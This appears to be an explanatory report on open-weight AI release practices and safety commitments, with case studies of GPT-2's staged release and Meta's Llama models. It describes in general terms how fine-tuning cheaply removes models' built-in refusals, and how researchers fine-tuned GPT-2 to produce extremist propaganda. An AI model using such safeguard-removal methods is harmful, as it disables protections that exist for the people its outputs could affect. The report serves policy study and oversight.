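# Release practices and safety commitments for open-weight model families

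## What an open-weight release is and what developers promise about it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds to an input. Developers of many of the strongest commercial models instead keep the weights on their own servers, and customers send requests through a website or a programming interface (API). Developers that publish weights mostly do so for a model family, a line of models under one name, such as Meta's Llama, Moonshot's Kimi or Z.ai's GLM.

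Open-weight releases have become more consequential as the models have improved. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. Before a release, developers commonly announce what the model can do, when they will publish its weights and which safety conditions they will meet first. Nobody can withdraw weights after publication, so the value of these statements depends mostly on what the developer does beforehand.

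### Open weights and open source

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) divides an advanced model into training data, code and weights. An open-weight release contains the weights, usually without the data or the full training code. "Open source" traditionally means releasing more than this, enough for others to inspect, rebuild and redistribute the whole system. The Open Source Initiative, which sets the standard definition for software, kept this stricter meaning in its definition for AI, and many releases that developers advertise as open source would not meet it.

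Someone who has only the weights can use and retrain the model, but cannot reproduce it from scratch or see what went into it. If a developer says it removed dangerous material from the training data, outsiders can test how the finished model behaves, but they cannot inspect the data to check this. Model cards, which developers publish alongside models to describe intended uses, test results and known limits, often omit even how much data the developer filtered out, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

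The weights are the part of a release that matters most for misuse, because training is the expensive step and anyone who downloads the weights doesn't have to repeat it. This also accounts for much of the benefit of releasing them. For example, DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a near-frontier model without asking the developer's permission.

### Why publication runs one way

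Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025 to show how hosted and open-weight models differ. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted itself, then restored the previous version after external evaluation found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. For the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, they counted more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and urged people to switch, but anyone with the old file could have kept it.

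Removing the official download makes a model harder to find, but it does not affect copies that people already hold or pass on. When a developer hosts a model, it can use the service's logs to spot misuse and close accounts. It receives no such logs when the model runs on someone else's computer. Many parties, often in several countries, may also modify and redistribute a downloaded model, so it can be hard to establish who introduced a harmful change.

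A licence does little to close this gap. Developers can forbid certain uses in the licence, but to enforce the ban they have to discover a breach and then find someone to pursue. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Llama models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

### From internal use to download

A developer can widen access to a model one step at a time. The table shows what each step involves.

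| Level of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing, unless someone steals the weights | Nothing |
| Selected testers | Send requests under an agreement | Exclusive knowledge of how the model behaves |
| Public hosted access | Send requests, including attempts to get round refusals | Personal selection of users; keeps filters, logs, account bans, rollback and shutdown |
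| Hosted fine-tuning | Train a variant on their own examples, on the developer's servers | Sole control over trained-in behaviour; keeps sight of the training examples, plus filters, logs and shutdown |
| Download | Run, alter, copy and redistribute the model | All remaining control over those copies |

Hosted fine-tuning comes closest to testing what would happen if the weights were published. Fine-tuning is further training on new examples, and outsiders can use it to weaken a model's refusals even when the developer keeps the weights. A company that runs such a service permanently has reason to screen the examples customers submit. But Casper and colleagues observe that a company using it as a step towards publishing the weights would normally leave the examples unrestricted, because it wants to see what people will do with the model once nobody is screening.

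A developer can also choose a less common option between open and closed release, such as keeping some of the model's layers on its own servers, tying the model to particular hardware, or releasing it in encrypted form and keeping control of the inputs. None of these is an open-weight release in the ordinary sense, because users cannot run the whole model independently. These methods are also immature. The encryption methods, for instance, work on models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than models near the frontier have.

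Staged release means moving through the levels in order, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. It is useful because a bad finding can still change the decision in the stages before the weights can be downloaded.

### Marginal risk

A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights can assess how dangerous the model is, or how much danger the release would add beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. This added danger is called marginal risk.

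Suppose 1,000 people of similar skill attempt a harmful task. With search engines and existing models, 20 succeed. With the new model as well, 23 succeed. The success rate is then 2.3%, but the new model's marginal risk is the increase of 0.3 percentage points. There is a good argument for basing the release decision on marginal risk. If the new model added nothing, withholding it would prevent no harm and would still deprive researchers and businesses of it.

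The number of added successes depends on the baseline. Suppose only 8 of the 1,000 would have succeeded without any AI. Against that baseline, the same model adds 15 successes, five times as many as in the first calculation. Both calculations are correct, but a developer that reports one without naming the baseline tells readers very little. Zhang notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

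Baselines also rise as developers release more models. If ten developers release models in turn, and each model adds three successes per thousand to what earlier releases made possible, every developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of 0.3 percentage points, even though successes have risen from 20 to 50 per thousand overall. A hosted closed model may have the same raw ability as the release candidate, but its filters and monitoring block some misuse. Counting it in the baseline as though anyone could use it freely makes the open release look safer than it is.

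### Two kinds of safeguard

Developers protect models with service-level guardrails and built-in safeguards. Service-level guardrails are filters and monitoring that run around the model, on the host's computers. Built-in safeguards are refusals and other safe behaviour that the developer has trained into the weights. Both apply on a hosted service, but only the built-in safeguards are included when the weights are published.

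The guardrails a developer runs on its hosted service are not included when someone downloads the weights. The developer can publish filtering software alongside the weights, and a company building a product on the model may well want it, but Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable for anyone who has the model, so they will not stop a determined misuser.

A model's built-in safeguards come with every copy and keep working for people who use it unmodified. Retraining a copy can weaken or remove them in that copy. This can happen by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety behaviour through ordinary fine-tuning, and standard tests often missed the change. Some people also remove safeguards deliberately, and many others can then use the result, because the altered copy is as easy to share as the original. Thousands of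 text models in circulation have been retrained specifically to remove refusals.

Researchers are trying to make built-in safeguards harder to remove, with modest results. Papers that propose a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but Casper and colleagues put the best resistance to attacks by other teams at several hundred training steps. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to remove even a defence that held for thousands of steps.

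Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data looks more durable, at least for whole technical fields such as the biology relevant to weapons, because neither prompting nor further training can make a model recall what it never learned. But the evidence is mixed across implementations, and a model without the knowledge can still reason from a textbook or scientific paper that a user supplies.

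To measure the risk of deliberate misuse, a developer therefore has to test the model after worst-case fine-tuning rather than as shipped. This means training the model to comply with harmful requests and measuring what it can then do. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing this before release.

### What kind of promise it is

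Announcements tend to mix statements that need different evidence. "The model matches the best closed systems at programming" describes a capability. "The weights will follow next month" states a plan. "We will not publish weights that give a novice real help with a biological weapon" sets a safety condition.

| Statement | Where it usually appears | Evidence that it held | Evidence that it failed |
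|---|---|---|---|
| Description of capability | Launch post, model card | Outside testers get similar results | Results fall well short, or testers find serious abilities the developer left out |
| Plan or date for a release | Launch post, public remarks by executives | The named weights are available by the date | The date passes, or a different or smaller model appears |
| Safety condition | Safety framework, sometimes repeated in the model card | Test results from before publication meet a threshold that the developer had already fixed | The weights appear without the required test or safeguard |

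The licence fits poorly in this scheme because it mainly binds users. A licence that bans military use is not evidence that the developer checked the model for military risks.

Publishing a model's weights makes promises about its capability easier to check, because anyone with enough computing power can rerun a benchmark on them, even years later. Promises about release dates are even easier to check. Safety conditions are much harder, because the decisive events happen inside the company. Most are if-then rules in a safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Such a rule can go years without applying because no model has reached the threshold. If a developer releases weights without reporting any tests, outsiders usually cannot tell whether it skipped them or kept them private. They can then fairly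 say that nobody has verified the promise, but not that the company broke it.

Even full disclosure has limits. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal danger in an AI system but "cannot show that it is safe". If a model is hosted, later monitoring can catch some of the dangers that tests miss. A developer about to publish weights has to set its threshold to allow for the uncertainty.

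### The Seoul commitments

Most safety frameworks trace back to a pledge that the UK and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the text and lists its sixteen original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai). Four more signatories joined later.

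Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and explain how the company would stay below them and what it would do if it reached one. Signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risk down. They may revise their approach if they explain the change publicly, so a fair check compares a release with the framework in force that day.

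The text does not treat publishing weights as a separate decision and mentions weights only as something to protect while they are "unreleased". "Deploy" can naturally be read to include publication, but the signatories did not say whether a model that is safe enough to host is also safe enough to publish. The pledge also applies only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer slightly behind the frontier could argue that its model is not covered.

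The signatories only partly complied. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, nine of which set conditions for halting a deployment. At that time METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still showed six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Several of these are known chiefly for open-weight models. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot had not signed the commitments, which are voluntary and carry no penalty for breaking them.

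### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The Code of Practice, published that July, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", broadly those whose capabilities rival those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

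Providers of models under a free and open-source licence can escape some of the Act's documentation duties, but the exemption ends where systemic risk begins. From there on, a developer that publishes weights owes what a closed developer owes. Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces the full text, and several of its provisions bear directly on open releases:

- Signatories may put a model on the market only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for gaps in their tests.
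- Safety measures must withstand hostile pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, and must suit the way the developer distributes the model. One listed example is to hold back the weights at first.
- The developer must give the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, a report justifying the decision. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though the Office can allow up to 15 business days more if it receives an interim version.
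- The duty to guard the weights against theft lasts until the developer publishes or deletes them.

Marginal-risk reasoning also appears in the Code. A developer can take on lighter duties for a model that scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on relevant tests and creates no new route to harm. The reference model must either predate the chapter or have gone through the full risk assessment. The second condition seems designed to prevent the drift in the ten-developer example, since a model that qualified for lighter duties by comparison could not easily serve as the reference for the next one. Under another, looser provision, a developer need not secure a model's weights if any model already available for download is more capable.

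Some remedies in the Code suit hosted models better than open-weight ones. If a risk proves unacceptable, the options include withdrawing or recalling the model, but neither is possible for copies that have already been downloaded.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed Google, Mistral and OpenAI among its signatories as of September 2026. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Thinking Machines were not on the list. Providers that don't sign must still comply with the EU AI Act and demonstrate their compliance by other means.

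Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections, have a provider take a model off the market and impose fines, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Fines are capped at 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts only in 2027.

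### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It makes safety frameworks, previously voluntary, compulsory for the largest developers. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for their frontier models that covers how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The duty to comply is important because a covered developer that publishes weights in breach of its own framework faces a legal problem as well as embarrassment.

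Developers still write the thresholds, and the framework requirement does not prescribe a particular test for downloadable models. A company could comply with the law by following a lenient framework. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill had also lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws that also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Much now depends on how California implements its own law. In *Trust but Verify*, published in November, a year after that law passed, Ziosi (2026) treats the state's decisions about implementation as unsettled and as having consequences for AI governance well beyond California.

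## GPT-2: weights released in four stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), but withheld the weights of the full version because it thought people might misuse the model. Over the next nine months it published four versions, from the smallest to the largest. This was the first staged release of a language model, and later developers borrowed the idea. OpenAI had no law or industry framework to follow at the time, five years before the Seoul commitments.

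### Why OpenAI held the full model back

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence or two, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. It was far better at producing coherent passages than earlier models, but only about half of its attempts were reasonable even on well-covered topics such as Brexit, and it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

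OpenAI said it was worried that people would use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Its examples included misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and phishing. It therefore published only the smallest version, with a technical paper and code for generating text, and withheld the dataset, the training code and the larger models.

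OpenAI called this an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped the delay would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months, but not to release anything more.

OpenAI's staff also had reasons for withholding GPT-2 that went beyond the model itself. Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and quotes a senior OpenAI employee who called withholding the model partly "a symbolic thing". Staff expected later models to be more dangerous and wanted researchers to get used to holding models back before it became urgent, which could be worthwhile even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. They had also seen Google researchers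 describe writing long, realistic articles as an exciting use for a similar model, and they wanted to draw attention to the risks first.

### Four sizes, four dates

In February, OpenAI seemed to be publishing only a small version. In May, it introduced the term "staged release" and explained that it would release the models gradually so that people could assess each one and its effects before the next came out.

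| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | The larger models could help people produce deceptive or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | Misuse risk was substantially lower than for the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
| 20 August | 774 million | Readers found GPT-2's text almost as credible as real news, and more than five groups had replicated the model |
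| 5 November | 1.5 billion | The text was only slightly more convincing than the previous version's, and there was no strong evidence of misuse |

OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million and later restated them.

OpenAI used only two of the usual levels of access: selected testers and download. From May it shared the two largest models with a few outside groups, but it ran no public hosted service where it could have monitored their use. At any point, the staging restricted only the sizes that OpenAI had not yet published. Thinking Machines, by contrast, widened access to a single model, Inkling, in stages in 2026.

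### What OpenAI learned between releases

OpenAI named four research partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect the model's text after fine-tuning. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) reports that OpenAI gave partners either the model itself or a secure interface for generating text. The partners' contract let OpenAI review their work for safety concerns before publication. By November, only Cornell and Middlebury had results in OpenAI's report.

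OpenAI reported the first Cornell result in August. In one group of readers, 72% had judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples to imitate a disinformation operation. In the same post that released the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI wrote that this and similar research made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

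Cornell's November results gave readers' credibility ratings, on a ten-point scale, for text from three sizes of GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small increase between the two larger models made it more inclined to release the full one.

OpenAI was judging marginal risk against its own previous release, which had already raised the credibility score by 0.65 points. The final release added only 0.19. OpenAI's original worry was deception at scale, but credibility ratings for single articles don't measure how cheaply someone could produce thousands of them.

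The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on material from four ideological positions: white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. The resulting models could generate propaganda for each, which confirmed that one of the feared misuses was technically possible. OpenAI later did similar worst-case fine-tuning on gpt-oss, on a larger scale.

OpenAI also built a detector by training an existing language model to distinguish GPT-2's output from the human-written web pages in its training data. It detected text from the full model about 95% of the time. OpenAI didn't consider this good enough to use alone. It had estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

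Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and its detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It will catch 9,500 machine-written posts but wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts will be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only 990. Detection was also harder in real conditions than in OpenAI's test. Accuracy depended heavily on the method used to pick each next word from the model's predictions, and fine-tuning the model lowered it further. OpenAI published the detector for researchers to study, but acknowledged that this would help adversaries evade it.

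OpenAI looked for misuse of the versions it had already published. Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential misusers into tiers, from people with few skills to well-resourced groups. By November, OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or cases of either. It conceded that it could not know about every threat. OpenAI had no usage logs from the downloaded models, and the most capable groups had the least reason to discuss their plans where OpenAI might see them.

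### Other teams rebuild the model

Staging could delay misuse only if nobody else published an equivalent model. Researchers from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI came close to doing so in late May with Grover, a model like GPT-2 that they had trained to write fake news. Human raters trusted its propaganda more than propaganda written by people. The team withheld the largest version, but published the training code and gave the weights to researchers who asked by email.

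In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it. He had spent about 200 hours and used roughly $43,000 worth of computing, which Google had given him free. OpenAI staff called him and explained the possible harms in more detail, but he still leaned towards release. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of future superintelligent systems, then persuaded him to keep the weights private. The researcher argued that GPT-2 probably wasn't very dangerous, but that breaking with OpenAI would weaken a habit of caution that the field would need later. Leahy's model turned out to be much weaker than the original.

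On 20 August, OpenAI wrote that nobody had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later, in *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published a 1.5-billion-parameter replica with its weights. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling. They estimated that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, and Gokaslan later told Shevlane that a patient person could do it for under $10,000. On standard measures of how well a model predicts text, the replica was generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774-million-parameter version.

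In September, the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 that let users specify the style and content of the text. Some researchers had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use to propagandists, and CTRL partly removed that difficulty. The Grover team then released its largest model, reasoning that others were already available.

After August, withholding the full GPT-2 could prevent little misuse, because people could download similar models. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that these models contributed to the decision to release. OpenAI itself said it continued with its schedule because it wanted to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

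The delay still had some effect. Shevlane calls the staged release a "partial success" and estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious actor could download a model similar to the full GPT-2. Several companies also cooperated. Hugging Face said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought OpenAI was exaggerating the risk of fake news but followed OpenAI's release policy out of respect. Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code without the weights.

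### The dispute over withholding

Many academic researchers objected at once. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summed up their complaints the day after the announcement. They thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. Some journalists had tried GPT-2 before other scientists could, which made matters worse. In its charter, published almost a year earlier, OpenAI had predicted that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. This makes it less likely that the decision was only a publicity stunt, but any lab that warns about its own model also advertises it. The attention also had a practical drawback, since Leahy said that the mystique around GPT-2 had made replicating it more appealing.

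Critics also complained that secrecy would slow research. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, argued that AI had advanced quickly because researchers could build on and check each other's work, and that other labs might follow OpenAI's example. Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead author, thought that withholding GPT-2 was the greater danger, because researchers could not develop defences against a model they could not study.

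OpenAI responded by sharing the larger models with partners and publishing about 250,000 text samples for each model and setting. One of its policy staff told Shevlane that machine-learning researchers could help with detection, but that predicting propagandists' behavior required disinformation experts.

OpenAI had only four research partners. Zellers's group asked for access, but OpenAI offered only a demonstration of a smaller version, which did not let them change how the model generated text, so they built Grover instead. The Brown students also wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get access. OpenAI's tight restrictions on researchers encouraged the replications that undermined its delayed release.

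The third complaint was that OpenAI had little evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous. Hugh Zhang pointed out that OpenAI's showcase story about unicorns contradicted itself, giving them first one horn and then four, and argued that no published sample was good enough for a malicious person to use directly. A correction to his article acknowledged that the unselected samples were closer in quality to the showcase than the original version had claimed. He also compared GPT-2 with Photoshop, which he thought does little harm because everyone knows that photographs can be fake. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, challenged the common assumption that wider access to AI is good in itself.

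Cornell's August result is evidence against Hugh Zhang's claim about quality, since most readers in that group found the articles credible. The absence of known misuse in November somewhat supports the sceptics. Neither settles the dispute, because OpenAI had argued for caution under uncertainty and for building habits early, and had never claimed to have proof of danger. Its argument did not depend on what people did with GPT-2.

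### What could have stopped the next release

Hugh Zhang had suggested that if OpenAI insisted on a delay, it should commit to a release date. OpenAI could also have committed to withholding the model if it found a specified result. It came closest in August, when it planned to publish the full model "in a few months" but added that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change that plan. It did not specify which findings or how much misuse would change it.

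OpenAI set no threshold, so it could interpret each result after seeing it. If it had decided in May to withhold any model that scored more than half a point above the last published one for credibility, that rule would have blocked the August release, based on the figures OpenAI published in November. It would also have blocked the full model, which scored 0.84 points above the 355-million-parameter version that would still have been the latest one published. The Middlebury study found that GPT-2 could produce extremist propaganda, but OpenAI released the full model anyway. OpenAI's detector also fell well short of the accuracy the company considered necessary in practice, but OpenAI had never made that accuracy a condition of release.

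Documented misuse was probably the evidence most likely to stop the final release. But the misuse would have had to occur, and OpenAI would have had to learn of it, within the eleven weeks between the last two releases. The absence of documented misuse of the smaller models was also weak evidence about the full model, because OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the text became more coherent. The partner studies were more informative about the full model, since partners could test it while OpenAI could still withhold it.

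OpenAI kept its promises about the release. It reported on its strategy after six months and published the full model within a few months of saying it planned to. But it had not set a safety condition precise enough for outsiders to judge whether the release met it.

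## Meta's Llama: from broad open release to selective release

Meta released four generations of its Llama family between 2023 and 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued during those years that open models were safer than closed ones. In 2026 Meta launched a new family, Muse, and kept its strongest models on its own servers. It still publishes the weights of smaller models and of versions it has already surpassed.

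### LLaMA leaks within about a week

Meta announced the first LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta approved applicants case by case for non-commercial work. Approved applicants downloaded the files, so Meta relied on the licence and their good faith.

On 3 March, someone posted a file-sharing link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them. The leaked models had no built-in safeguards, because Meta had trained them only to predict text.

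Vetting applicants is a weak safeguard against leaks when everyone approved receives the whole model. Suppose a developer approves 1,000 people, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the files. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. OpenAI had taken less of this risk by sharing the larger GPT-2 models with only a few partners.

In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg to criticise how freely Meta had distributed LLaMA. Six weeks later, Meta released the model's successor, Llama 2, to almost everyone.

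### Llama 2 and its use policy

Meta published Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Anyone who accepted the licence could download it and use it commercially, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. An acceptable use policy banned military work, weapons development, fraud and other harmful uses.

Each size came in a base version without safety training and a chat version that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. Meta reported that more than 350 people had tried to provoke harmful answers from the models during development. It held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time to do enough of this testing. Developers rarely withhold weights for this reason. Five weeks later, though, Meta published Code Llama, a programming model that included a version built on the same 34-billion-parameter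 base.

The safeguards in the chat versions were cheap to remove. In October 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported spending less than $200 per model to retrain all three sizes to comply with harmful requests. People intending misuse could also skip this step and start from the base version.

Meta could change the use policy at any time. In November 2024, shortly after reports that Chinese military researchers had used a Llama model, Meta exempted US defence agencies and their contractors from the policy's ban on military use.

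### Llama 3.1 405B arrives as announced

On 18 April 2024, Meta published Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and announced that it was still training one with more than 400 billion. It gave early benchmark results for the unfinished model and said that more models would follow in the coming months, along with a detailed research paper. According to Fortune (2025), Zuckerberg said on a podcast in 2024 that it might not be safe to open a model if AI capabilities changed significantly.

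Meta kept the promise on 23 July, when it published Llama 3.1 405B together with the paper. The model was close in size and ability to what Meta had described in April.

Zuckerberg argued in a letter published with the release that open models should be safer because outsiders could scrutinise them more widely. He also argued that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to "check bad actors with less compute" (quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*). The second argument is strongest where defenders can use computing power to protect themselves, such as by scanning software for flaws. It is less convincing for biological weapons, where more computing power may not help a government stop an attack in time.

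The letter also used a version of the marginal risk argument. Zuckerberg proposed asking first whether a model could facilitate more harm than information people can quickly find through a search engine, in a passage reproduced in Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay*. But Time reported warnings from AI safety researchers that open release had already contributed to harms such as deepfakes and could lead to much worse.

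He also made a business argument. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving Llama away would not undercut its revenue as it would OpenAI's or Anthropic's. He expected AI to remain competitive, so publishing any one model would not give rivals a massive advantage.

Meta's technical report described two experiments that tested whether Llama 3 helped people do harm. In the first, pairs of people with low or moderate skills had six hours to plan a fictional chemical or biological attack. Some pairs had only the web, while others also had a Llama model with search, scientific papers and tools for running code. Specialists graded the plans, and Meta found no significant improvement among the pairs with Llama. In the second, 62 Meta employees, half of them experienced in offensive security, attempted hacking challenges first without the 405-billion-parameter model and then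 with it. Meta again found no significant improvement.

Meta chose a demanding baseline for these experiments because the comparison groups had no chatbot, which meant Meta could not discount help that other models already provided. But the first experiment tested only planning, and an attacker with a plan would still have to do the laboratory work. Casper and colleagues also did not count Meta among developers that had reported worst-case fine-tuning before a release.

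### The Frontier AI Framework of 2025

Meta had signed the Seoul commitments, and it published its safety framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. The Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025) set out a procedure with four main steps.

1. Meta listed six catastrophic outcomes, three involving cyberattacks or fraud and three involving chemical or biological weapons. An outcome qualified only if it was plausible, catastrophic, impossible to achieve with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to reverse.
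2. For each outcome, it described one or more threat scenarios, meaning ways in which people might use a model to bring the outcome about. In one, a small group with low or moderate skills learns to complete complex chemical or biological procedures.
3. It identified the capabilities a model would need for each scenario and tested for them. If the model performed well enough, Meta would run deeper tests, which could include uplift studies. An uplift study compares how well people complete a task with and without the model.
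4. It assigned the model a risk level of moderate, high or critical.

Meta could release a model at the moderate level. A model was "high" if it gave significant uplift towards a threat scenario without making it possible, and Meta promised not to release such a model externally unless it first reduced the risk to moderate. A model was "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could find no way to mitigate the risk. Meta would then stop development, limit access to a few experts and investigate whether an attacker would still face other obstacles. If it found some, it could add them to the framework as new scenarios and assign the model a lower level.

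The word "uniquely" made the critical level very hard to reach. Meta defined it to mean that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. If a rival had already published a model that could do the same thing, Meta's model would not reach the critical level.

Meta defined uplift relative to a comparison group that could use textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". This baseline was more permissive than the one Meta had used for Llama 3.1, and it rose with every model release, including Meta's own. Read literally, the rules would let Meta assign a moderate risk rating to a model that could help someone carry out an attack, and publish it, if existing models already helped just as much.

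Meta set no numerical thresholds for uplift because, it said, the science was not good enough to support them. It left the final assessment to senior executives. It promised to test each model with its planned form of release in mind, including tools that attackers might add, but did not explicitly promise to retrain the model to remove its refusals as part of this testing. Some of the mitigations it gave as examples, such as fine-tuning, remain in a model after it is downloaded, but the misuse filters and location blocks work only on a hosted service. In the same document, Meta said it intended to keep releasing models openly.

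### Llama 4: two models published and one previewed

Two months later, on 5 April 2025, Meta announced three Llama 4 models. It immediately published the weights of Scout and Maverick. The third, Behemoth, had nearly two trillion parameters and was still in training, but Meta was already using it to help train the two smaller models. Meta called Behemoth "one of the smartest LLMs in the world" and reported benchmark results, which outsiders could not check without access to the model.

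Within days, a dispute broke out over the version of Maverick that Meta had submitted to LMArena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Maverick ranked near the top, but Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation rather than the weights it had published. Meta's announcement described the entry as experimental, though LMArena's operators said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. The published version ranked much lower when they tested it, so the high score was little evidence of how well the downloadable model performed.

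According to *Life After Llama*, critics separately alleged that Llama 4's training data contained benchmark answers. Meta denied training on test sets. By June, Fortune (2025) was calling Llama 4 a flop whose launch had seemed rushed.

In May 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was delaying Behemoth because engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. Meta had still not released it by 13 June (Fortune, 2025). In July, The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training the model but held it back because of poor internal results, and that leaders of the company's new AI lab had discussed abandoning it for a closed model.

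Meta never published Behemoth's weights. Its next open model came in August 2026, more than a year after the previous one, according to SiliconANGLE. Meta does not appear to have formally announced Behemoth's cancellation, but it has since moved to a different model family. Developers had some reason to expect Behemoth's release because Meta had given a similar preview of Llama 3.1 405B and then released it as promised. Meta reportedly withheld Behemoth because of its performance, and there is little sign that a safety test blocked the release.

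### A more cautious statement in July 2025

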